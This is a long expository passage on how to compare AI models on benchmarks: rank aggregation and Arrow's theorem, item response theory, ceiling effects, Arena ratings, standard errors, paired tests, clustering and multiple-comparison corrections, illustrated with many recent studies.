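Nine configurations have scores on the same 86 tasks. Differences in which tasks each configuration does relatively well on account for 49% of the variation in their single-run scores, and prediction noise accounts for 20%. These differences are repeatable. When Tu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort five more times on a sample of tasks, its advantage or disadvantage on each task correlated at 0.64 with that in the original run.

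Yet scientific discipline explains only about 5% of this interaction, and even that could be chance (*P* = 0.08). The finer division into subfields explains nothing beyond chance. Each discipline has a different leader, but this is not firm evidence of specialization. Tu and colleagues checked by splitting the tasks at random into blocks of the same sizes as the disciplines. The rankings in different disciplines correlate at 0.45 on average, against a median of 0.62 for the random blocks, but 9% of the random splits gave a lower correlation than the disciplines did. The same check would be useful for any leaderboard that reports a winner for each category.

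The differences between models change from one experiment to the next. On a task about how efficiently eight boron compounds fluoresce, all 13 configurations ran long quantum-chemistry calculations. The five that ranked the compounds by the processes that drain energy from the excited state scored between 0.55 and 0.88. The four that ranked them mainly by the strength of the light-emitting transition scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Knowing that a task is labeled "chemistry" isn't enough to predict which ranking method a model will choose.

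Some skill labels may still be useful. Every task in the benchmark has the same format, and the four sciences are closer to one another than mathematics is to writing or negotiation. Lu and colleagues' categories span those kinds of work, and their models' ranking changed a good deal from one category to another, although some of that change was noise because there was only one attempt per task. Labels for the kind of work may predict a model's strengths better than labels for the subject.

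Tu and colleagues also used simulations to test how much their ranking depends on the choice of tasks. Six configurations score clearly above the other seven. When they simulated repeat runs on the same tasks, the six stayed on top 98.6% of the time. When they also simulated drawing a new sample of tasks, that fell to 69.2%. The split is therefore quite secure for these 100 tasks but much less so for predicting experiments in general.

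The comparison is also affected by which tasks each model has scores for and how the tasks were chosen. Safety filters left Claude Opus 5.5 with scores on 44 of the 100 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 with scores on 30, so their plain averages cover different tasks from the other models' averages. Adjusting for the difficulty of those tasks moves Fable from second place to fourth. Tu and colleagues chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly from trial runs of GPT-6 Astra.

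They also made 16 private tasks from unpublished experiments without looking at any model's scores. No two configurations differ detectably on these tasks. Qwen3.8, which came last on the public tasks with 0.227, scores 0.392 on the private ones, compared with 0.297 for Astra at medium effort. These results don't establish that the selection of public tasks caused the reversal. Choosing tasks that Astra found hard should have lowered its public score, but that score was high, at 0.431, and the 95% interval for its private score runs from 0.06 to 0.53.

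### Averages or ranks

The leader can also depend on how a benchmark combines its tasks. If model A is ahead by 1 point on four tasks and model B is ahead by 14 on a fifth, B has the higher average by 2 points, but A wins four of the five tasks. Averaging makes sense when a point is worth the same on every task. If it isn't, the tasks with the most widely spread scores affect the average most. Ranking the models on each task and combining the ranks avoids this, but it treats a lead of a tenth of a point the same as a lead of 20 points.

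Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This lets them apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method that uses only the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

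- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- It puts A above B whenever A beats B on every task.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks rank those two, and not on which other models take part.

Most rank-based benchmarks use the win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, and this breaks the last condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, models P, Q and R take nine tasks, and then a fourth model, S, joins:

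| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first P and Q tie with 10 wins each, and R has 7. The order of P, Q and R stays the same on every task when S arrives. But Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on only six, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16. (Zhang and Hardt give P 17, a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

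Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages, so Zhang and Hardt measured how stable existing benchmarks are. They defined diversity as the disagreement between the tasks' rankings, from 0 when all the rankings are the same to 1 when they look random. For seven benchmarks that use averages, they defined sensitivity as the largest share of model pairs whose order they could reverse by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13 and a sensitivity of 0.12, while the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82 and a sensitivity of 0.54. For eleven rank-based benchmarks, they tested sensitivity by adding weaker models instead, and the correlation was 0.61.

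Zhang and Hardt call these changes irrelevant because they leave each task's ranking of the models alone. In an average, though, random answers shrink all the gaps on a task by the same factor, which amounts to giving that task less weight. The search looked for the most disruptive combination of weights and could cut a task's weight to about a hundredth. We should expect a trade-off, because extreme weights can reverse many pairs of models when tasks disagree but none when every task ranks the models alike. The 0.54 is therefore a worst case, not the effect of an ordinary change of tasks. When every task kept at least half its correct answers, the share for the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 0.13, which is still large for a choice of weights that few readers would notice.

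In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply to the use of Arrow's theorem. The theorem requires a method to handle every conceivable combination of rankings, and they argue that real benchmarks produce much more orderly ones. They study pairwise majority, which puts model A above model B if A ranks higher on more tasks. Other models can't affect that comparison, but the results can form a circle. In the example above, P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Circles can't arise if, for instance, the number of tasks is odd and the models can be lined up so that, on every task, models rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked model on either side.

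In a test on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam, pairwise majority voting gave a consistent order in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. But the voters were measures such as accuracy and running time, not tasks. Four of the six measures were versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match an answer, so their agreement shows little. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the share of consistent orders fell to 80.84%. The test doesn't show how often voting by tasks would produce a consistent order, which probably depends on how diverse the tasks are.

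Gordienko and colleagues also suggest what to do when there is no consistent order. A model that beats every other in pairwise comparisons can still count as the winner. If there is no such model, they report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The same method works when the voters are tasks. For P, Q and R, the shortlist contains all three, so naming a leader requires first deciding which of the nine tasks matter most.

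## How does task difficulty shrink or stretch a gap in scores?

Two models can be five points apart on tasks they solve about half the time and only one point apart on tasks they nearly always solve, even though neither has any special strengths. Item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed to score tests taken by people, explains why and provides a scale on which the two gaps are equal.

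### The chance of success on one task

Item response theory gives each model an ability and each task, or item, a difficulty, and puts both on the same scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance that a model of ability *θ* solves an item of difficulty *b* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It approaches 100% on much easier items and 0% on much harder ones.

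Suppose model A has an ability of 0.1 and model B an ability of −0.1, so that A is ahead by 0.2:

| Difficulty of the items | A solves | B solves | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| −1.5 | 83.2% | 80.2% | 3.0 |
| 0 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 19.8% | 16.8% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.2% | 4.3% | 0.9 |

A's advantage in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in points is more than five times as large in the middle as at either end. This is because the steepness of the curve is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at a 50% chance of success and only 0.0475 at 95% or 5%. Multiplying the steepness by A's advantage of 0.2 gives gaps of about 5 points and 1 point. Near the top and bottom of the score range, models of different ability get almost the same score, which is known as a ceiling or floor effect.

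The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A's odds are 1.22 times B's in every row, because *e*<sup>0.2</sup> is 1.22. The ability scale is therefore a scale of log-odds, so equal steps along it multiply the odds by the same factor, whatever the task's difficulty.

Many researchers add a slope *a* for each item, called its discrimination, and replace *θ* − *b* with *a*(*θ* − *b*). An item with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0 would separate A and B by 10 points instead of 5. But a steep item separates models well only when their abilities are near its difficulty. If the same item had a difficulty of 3, the gap would be a tenth of a point.

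*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes two further settings, a lower limit that accounts for lucky guesses and an upper limit for questions that even the best models sometimes get wrong. Guessing alone gives 25% on a four-option multiple-choice question, so the curve covers only three quarters of the range. A's largest possible lead then falls from 5 points to less than 4.

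Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that an item's information, or how much it helps to estimate a model's ability, is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), where *a* is the item's slope and *P* is the model's chance of answering correctly. If slopes are equal, about five items that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly provide as much information as one item with a 50% chance. This can't explain why SAFI's spread narrowed on harder tasks, because all those averages lie between 50 and 62, where the curve relating ability to score is almost equally steep.

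### Easy and impossible tasks in the average

Suppose models A and B score 52.5% and 47.5% on 100 tasks. If we add 100 tasks that both models always solve and 100 that neither can solve, the gap falls from 5.0 points to 1.7. A still solves five more tasks than B, but we now divide by 300.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, an AI agent has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 published entries task by task. The ten best entries all solve the same 285 tasks and fail the same 51, so differences in their scores come only from the remaining 164.

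The two leaders each solve 396 tasks and the eighth-placed entry solves 382. This 14-task difference is a gap of 2.8 points on the full test and 8.5 points on the 164 tasks. The larger gap is not stronger evidence, because it comes from the same difference in tasks solved.

How informative a task is depends on which systems take the test. Across all 134 entries, 94% of the tasks separate some systems from others. The test is most informative about systems slightly less able than the median entry. It provides 2.3 times as much information about the median entry as about an entry in the top ten.

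Some of the 51 failed tasks may be faulty, but Liu and colleagues have evidence that many are just hard. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. They put 49% of the 285 solved tasks at under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the failed ones.

A test needs fewer tasks when their difficulty suits the system being tested. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used 166 runs of the same benchmark to simulate an adaptive test, which matches the difficulty of each new task to the current estimate of the system's ability. After 25 tasks, the estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. But the runs range from 0.4% to 79.2% of tasks solved, and a high correlation over such a wide range doesn't mean that 25 tasks could separate the two leaders.

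### Putting models and problems on one scale

A score of 70% on easy problems reflects a different ability from a score of 70% on hard ones, so researchers need estimates of difficulty to compare the two. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimated the difficulty of 820 expert-written problems together with the abilities of 53 configurations, nearly all of them a language model at a particular level of thinking effort. Five language models graded the answers, with partial credit. The researchers converted the grades to log-odds and allowed for each grader's leniency.

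The published abilities span about 3 units. When Patel and colleagues estimated ability separately for different kinds of problems, most configurations stayed within a few tenths of a unit of their overall ability, and the rankings were similar for most kinds of problems. So at least on GIM, a configuration's percentages can differ a lot between easy and hard categories while its estimated ability hardly changes.

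A few tenths of a unit is small compared with the whole range but larger than many gaps between neighbouring models, so it could change which of two similar models leads in a category. The stability may also come from GIM's design. Each problem is meant to require several kinds of reasoning, so the categories overlap. A benchmark with a separate test for each skill might give less stable abilities.

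Knowledge problems are the main exception. The leading models are much closer together on problems labelled biology, chemistry or web search than on reasoning problems. These gaps are measured on the ability scale, which already allows for difficulty, so an ordinary ceiling effect shouldn't be the cause. Thinking time is a likely reason. Raising it from low to high adds about 0.8 units on problems about time or intuition but only about 0.35 on biology and chemistry. If extra thinking helps less with recalling facts, configurations with different thinking times will be closer together on factual questions.

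Replacing plain averages with ability estimates usually changes the distances between models more than their order. On GIM, the two measures correlate at about 0.99. If every item has the same slope and all models take the same items, both measures must rank the models in the same order.

Missing answers can make the ranking by average score differ from the ranking by estimated ability. GPT-5.4 averages 62.0% at high effort and 61.6% at the highest effort, where it more often fails to return an answer. Patel and colleagues treat these failures as missing instead of wrong, and estimate its ability at 1.21 at high effort and 1.23 at the highest. They describe this as the correct order, but each estimate has a margin of about 0.05, so the two settings are better described as tied.

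### When leading models reach the ceiling

Benchmark designers call a test saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives what looks like an example, using scores from 34 models, mostly as reported by the companies that made them. The five best models on SWE-bench Verified are only 1.3 points apart on that benchmark, but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

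Part of this contrast comes from how Amin chose the five models. The five models with the highest scores on one test are bound to be fairly close together on that test, but not necessarily on another. Across the panel, GPQA scores typically differ by 8.2 points from what the SWE-bench scores predict, so five models with the same SWE-bench score could easily be 9 points apart on GPQA, even if neither test were saturated.

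The height of the scores doesn't explain the contrast either. The five models score about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and one of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scores 80.8% there and 91.3% on GPQA. If both tests had items of similar difficulty and slope throughout, GPQA should show the smaller gaps because its scores are nearer the ceiling. But an average of 80% can come from many tasks that every leading model solves and some that none of them solves, as it does for the top ten entries in Liu and colleagues' analysis. Such a test can stop separating the leading models well before they reach 100%.

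Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from floor to ceiling in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, so no two models could be more than about 5 points apart. Later that year GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs reported in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved partly different problems in the two runs, eight in all. Each problem is worth about 2 points, so near the floor a single lucky solution could change the models' ranking.

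*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the test in September 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98%. A model that scored 94% would be less than 4 points behind but would fail two and a half times as many problems. How much such a gap matters depends on how serious a failure is. The change from 5% to 97.6% isn't an exact measure of progress because the problems changed, but no plausible revision could account for most of the increase.

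### Rating points and win rates

Arena ratings have no fixed maximum, because Arena's voters compare models with one another instead of marking answers to fixed questions. The formula is nearly the same as the Rasch model's, with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

*R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean even odds, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab presents paired comparisons and item response theory together as ways to infer an ability that no one can observe directly.

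Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses Arena ratings to argue that the leading models are converging. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481, all within 25 points. A 25-point lead corresponds to a 54% win rate, so voters would prefer the higher-rated model only slightly more often.

Easy prompts can shrink these gaps too. Suppose voters prefer A to B 60% of the time on demanding prompts but choose at random on simple ones, such as greetings. A would lead by 70 rating points on the demanding prompts alone. If half the prompts are simple, A's overall win rate is 55% and its lead falls to 35 points. Two models with a small gap in overall ratings can therefore have a larger gap on the prompts where the choice of model matters.

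The report also states that the best US model leads the best Chinese model by 2.7%. Their ratings are 1,503 and 1,464, so the gap is 39 points, which is 2.7% of the lower rating and 2.6% of the higher one. Stanford HAI seems to have divided by the lower rating in some places and the higher rating in others, since it gives the 49-point gap between the best closed model and the best model with downloadable weights as both 3.4% and 3.3%.

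These percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, all predicted win rates would stay the same, but the US lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. Percentages of a Celsius temperature have the same problem. The ability scale has no natural zero either, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) show in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, so it makes no sense to say one model has 10% more ability than another.

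Win rates are easier to interpret than point leads. The US lead of 39 points corresponds to a win rate of 56%. Closed models' lead over downloadable ones corresponds to a win rate of 73% in May 2023, 51% in August 2024 and 57% in March 2026. So that gap shrank a great deal, but some of it has since returned.

### Where the ability scale can mislead

Gaps on the ability scale are comparable only if the formula fits the data reasonably well. GIM's version accounts for 64% of the variation in the converted scores, but a typical single score is still 2.2 units from its predicted value. That is large compared with the 3 units between the best and worst configurations.

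Averaging over 820 problems removes much of this error, but GIM's margins of 0.05 are probably too small. Patel and colleagues estimated each configuration's ability separately on the 615 public and 205 private problems. The median difference between the two estimates is 0.13, about three times what those margins imply. One likely reason is that the formula for the margins counts the five graders' scores for the same answer as independent evidence.

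A single ability may also not be enough to explain models' scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted item response models to 192 language models' answers on eight safety benchmarks. One underlying ability accounts for only 47% of the variation in results across the benchmarks, while three account for 77%. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a single "safety" ability would hide the difference between a careful model and one that refuses too much.

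Unequal slopes may matter less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes differ on all eight benchmarks, and Bulut found the same on SWE-bench Verified. But in Bulut's data, ability estimates made with and without separate slopes correlate at 0.995.

Slopes can still change which of two similar models ranks higher. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if they fail on items with different slopes. They also argue that the usual formulas treat a model's mistakes as random and independent, whereas language models often make systematic mistakes that depend on wording or format.

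Estimating difficulties and slopes takes many test takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that data from AI benchmarks often differ from data from human tests. According to Bulut, they found that 30 models are too few to estimate items' properties well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves to check such estimates. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the steepest estimated slopes in one half kept only 28% of their slope in the other, or 68% when the researchers restrained extreme estimates.

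Four models, as in Jadhav and Danve's study, are too few to produce a reliable ability scale, and running the same four again wouldn't add any more. The researchers would need task difficulties already estimated from a larger group of models.

Errors in an answer key distort comparisons between models more as scores rise. Suppose a test has 100 questions and three of its official answers are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 97. A weaker model that makes one real mistake but gives the official answer to two of the faulty questions, perhaps because it saw them in training, scores 98. If scores averaged 50%, three faulty questions would matter much less, because models of different ability would also differ on many sound ones.

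Land and Bikel used item response theory to find mislabelled questions. On a sound question, stronger models agree with the official answer more often than weaker models do, so if they agree with it less often, the official answer is probably wrong. In data from 114 models on seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were judged mislabelled, though most of these judgments came from GPT-5.4 rather than human experts.

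Land and Bikel also found that one model built to score other models' answers agreed with the wrong official answers 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. This could mean that its training data included the test questions or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

It is hard to say how common faulty questions are. A Stanford HAI chart gives "invalid question rates" from 2% to 42% on nine benchmarks, with the highest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that reviewers confirmed as invalid, so the 42% may describe only those 50 questions rather than all of GSM8K. When two models score near the maximum, the questions they miss are a better guide than these rates, and are usually few enough to check by hand.

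## How large a gap can a test detect?

A test can detect a gap only if it is large compared with how much it varies from one sample of questions to the next. A 4-point lead can therefore be good evidence on one benchmark and very weak on another.

### The standard error of an average and of a gap

The standard error of an average is its typical distance from the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. If a model's scores on *n* questions have variance Var(*A*), then

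$$SE(A) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)}{n}}$$

When each answer scores 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. If a model answers half of 500 questions correctly, the variance is 0.25 and the standard error of its accuracy is 2.2 percentage points. The usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 4.4 points here.

The standard error of a gap comes from the differences between the two models' scores on each question:

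$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B), \qquad SE(A-B) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A-B)}{n}}$$

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and this reduces the standard error of the gap. For two models at about 50% on the 500 questions, the standard error is 3.2 points if their scores are uncorrelated and 2.0 points if the correlation is 0.6. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if equally good models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time (*p* < 0.05), which requires a gap of about 1.96 standard errors. The smallest significant gap is therefore 6.2 points with no correlation and 3.9 points with a correlation of 0.6.

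Comparing two models by their score differences on the same questions is called a paired comparison. With yes/no scores, only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. A correlation of 0.6 means there are about 100 such questions out of 500. If A gets 60 of them right and B gets the other 40, A leads by 20 questions, which is 2.0 standard errors (20 divided by the square root of 100). If the models had disagreed on 250 questions, the same 20-question lead would be only 1.3 standard errors. McNemar's test is the standard version of this calculation.

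Even when the true gap is 1.96 standard errors, a test will miss it about half the time, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the usual target, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 5.6 points in the example with a correlation of 0.6.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, applied this stricter standard to 40 gaps between models on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 11 did not meet it. One of the 11 was a gap of 0.46 points between two small models on 10,042 questions. This gap is significant by an approximate version of McNemar's test (*p* = 0.049) but not by the exact version (*p* = 0.054). A test would need about twice as many questions to detect a gap of that size reliably. Kotawala also found that, for the median pair of models, an unpaired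 comparison would need 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Besides prediction noise, a gap is subject to data noise, which arises because the test happens to contain one sample of questions and not another. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A-B]\big)}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A-B]\big)}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

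Here *x* is a question. The first term measures how much the models' expected difference varies from question to question. The second term, the prediction variance, measures how much the difference varies between runs on the same question, averaged over the questions. Averaging *K* answers per question divides only the second term by *K*.

Data noise is easy to overlook because rerunning the same test never reveals it. Suppose model A always answers the same 50 of 100 true/false questions correctly, and model B always answers the same 52 correctly. B would lead by 2 points on every rerun. But if each model gets a random half or so of such questions right, A could easily score higher on a new set of 100.

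Wang measured both kinds of noise by comparing every model with every other, question by question. This all-pairs design covered more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. On most benchmarks the results follow a simple rule of thumb:

$$SE(A-B) \approx SE(A)$$

The standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as that of one model's average. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large, so this similarity implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. For two models of similar accuracy with one answer each per question, a gap is therefore roughly significant when it is larger than half the full length of either model's 95% error bar.

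Wang explains the rule with a simple theory, which assumes that two equally able models have the same chance of success on each question and that most of these chances are close to 0 or 1. The models' answers then differ only by luck, and the variance of the difference is exactly *p*(1 − *p*). The rule also fits many results where data noise is the larger part, which the theory doesn't explain. The rule fails when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, where their answers are nearly independent. Wang's data all come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of scoring.

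In paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise is typically less than half of that from prediction noise. Averaging over repeated answers can therefore make a test much more sensitive. Wang gives this example for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models at about 50% accuracy. The last column multiplies the standard error by 2.8:

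| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Pairing and averaging together lower the smallest significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4, with the same 164 problems.

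Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Suppose a model's chances of success on true/false questions are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Its data variance is 1/12 and its prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the prediction variance falls to zero, but the data variance triples to 1/4 and the total is unchanged. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, are consistent with this. Data noise is larger at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, prediction noise is smaller, and the total is the same.

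Averaging also changes what the test measures. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has 90%, their averages differ by 30 points. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score close to 100%. Someone who can check answers automatically may prefer the model with the lower average. A model with a 10% chance on every problem will solve them all with enough attempts, while one that always solves the same half and never the rest will stay at 50%.

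### How many questions a test needs

Before running a test, researchers can work out the number of questions they need. With *K* answers per question from each model, Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap *δ* is

$$n = \frac{2.8^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)$$

where *ω*² is the data variance of the difference and *σ*² is each model's prediction variance.

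Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, assuming that each model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, and that there is no prediction noise. The calculation uses 1/9 for *ω*², but these assumptions give 1/12, so 727 questions would be enough. If each model instead gives one yes/no answer per question, and its chances of answering correctly have the same even spread, prediction noise raises the number to about 3,600. With ten answers per question, the number is about 1,000, which is also the minimum size Miller suggests for new benchmarks.

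Many tests of AI agents are far smaller than that. According to Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the usual error bars are much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Using 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which is reliable only for large samples. For example, if a model answers all 30 questions on a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about once in 24 attempts. Resampling the 30 answers doesn't help, because every resample is perfect too. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods for small tests, including Bayesian ones.

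### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far treat the questions as independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one text or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misunderstands the text may get all of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for this. For a gap between two models, the formula is

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} d_i\Big)^2}$$

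where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between the models on question *i* minus their average difference, and *c* is a group of questions. If the differences within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

Miller measured the effect of clustering on the average scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering triples the standard error, so the test is about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rises by 88%. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rises by only 10%.

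A gap between two models can stop being significant once the standard error accounts for clustering among related questions. In an invented example from Miller, two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM. If the 2,500 questions were independent, the standard error would be about 1.0 and the gap would be significant, but the clustered standard error is 1.7, which makes the gap insignificant. Kotawala found a similar effect among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to detect reliably, and the number rose to six when Kotawala treated the exam's 14 subjects as clusters.

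### When there are many comparisons

Nine models make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and researchers tested every pair at the 5% level, they could expect about two false positives. Comparing only the best and worst models has the same problem, because theirs is the largest of the 36 gaps. With nine equal models, that gap would average about 2.1 standard errors, enough to look significant. With four models, as in Jadhav and Danve's study, it would average about 1.5. A spread of 3.6 points between four models is therefore weaker evidence than a 3.6-point gap between two models chosen in advance.

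The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a *p*-value must be below 0.0014 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but limits the chance of any false positive just as well. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one test fewer, and so on until a *p*-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient still, allowing some false positives but keeping their expected share of the significant results below 5%.

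Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on which comparisons the researchers correct for together. *After the Fix* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can benefit from corrected records of earlier work, reports a difference with a *p*-value of 0.025 when corrected for the six comparisons of its kind, and 0.075 when corrected for all 24 comparisons in the study.

### Three benchmarks with similar gaps and different verdicts

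An accounting benchmark from the company Mercor has 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. Experts wrote pass/fail criteria for each task, and a model's score is the share it meets, averaged over three runs. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested nine models and found that 34 of the 36 gaps between pairs of models remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including three gaps smaller than 4 points.

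*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 software tasks written by practising engineers, also giving partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. This 3.6-point gap is the same size as the one above, but it is not significant because its 95% interval, −1.4 to +9.7 points, includes zero.

*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models on 600 tasks in which an agent has to sort out conflicting reports and instructions from other agents. Each model has at most 20 steps per task and passes only if it meets every requirement. The leading group consists of Claude Opus 5, which had the highest pass rate, and six models that do not differ significantly from it. Only two of the 21 pairs within this group differ significantly after a Bonferroni correction, but this count overstates how uniform the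 group is, because the six pairs that include Opus are non-significant by definition.

Four of the gaps from these studies are close in size. Their standard errors follow from the published intervals and *p*-values:

| Study | Models | Tasks | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchek and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 | 160 | 3.8 | at most 1.9 | yes |
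| Vrdoljak and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 3.6 | 2.8 | no |
| Lai and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 600 | 4.5 | about 1.2 | yes |
| Lai and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra | 600 | 5.2 | about 1.6 | no |

The number of tasks explains much of the contrast between the first two rows, but not all of it. With 160 tasks of the same kind, the standard error of the 3.6-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra would be 2.2 points, and the gap would still not be significant. The two models are also good at different tasks. Their task scores correlate at only 0.42 and differ by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. If the correlation were 0.8 on the same 100 tasks, the standard error would be 1.7 points and the same gap would be significant.

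More runs per task would help Vrdoljak and colleagues very little. The intervals they report for repeat runs imply that prediction noise accounts for only about a fifth of the variance that remains in the gap after five runs per task. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would fall only from 2.8 to about 2.5 points. They would need nearly 500 tasks to reliably detect a true gap of 3.6 points.

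Lai and colleagues compare Sol and Opus with Terra on the same tasks, and only the smaller gap is significant. Sol passes 27 more tasks than Terra, and Opus passes 31 more. The *p*-values imply that Sol and Terra have different results on only about 50 tasks, while Opus and Terra differ on about 90. A lead of 27 across 50 differing results is stronger evidence of a real difference than a lead of 31 across 90. Sol and Terra may agree so often because they come from the same developer.

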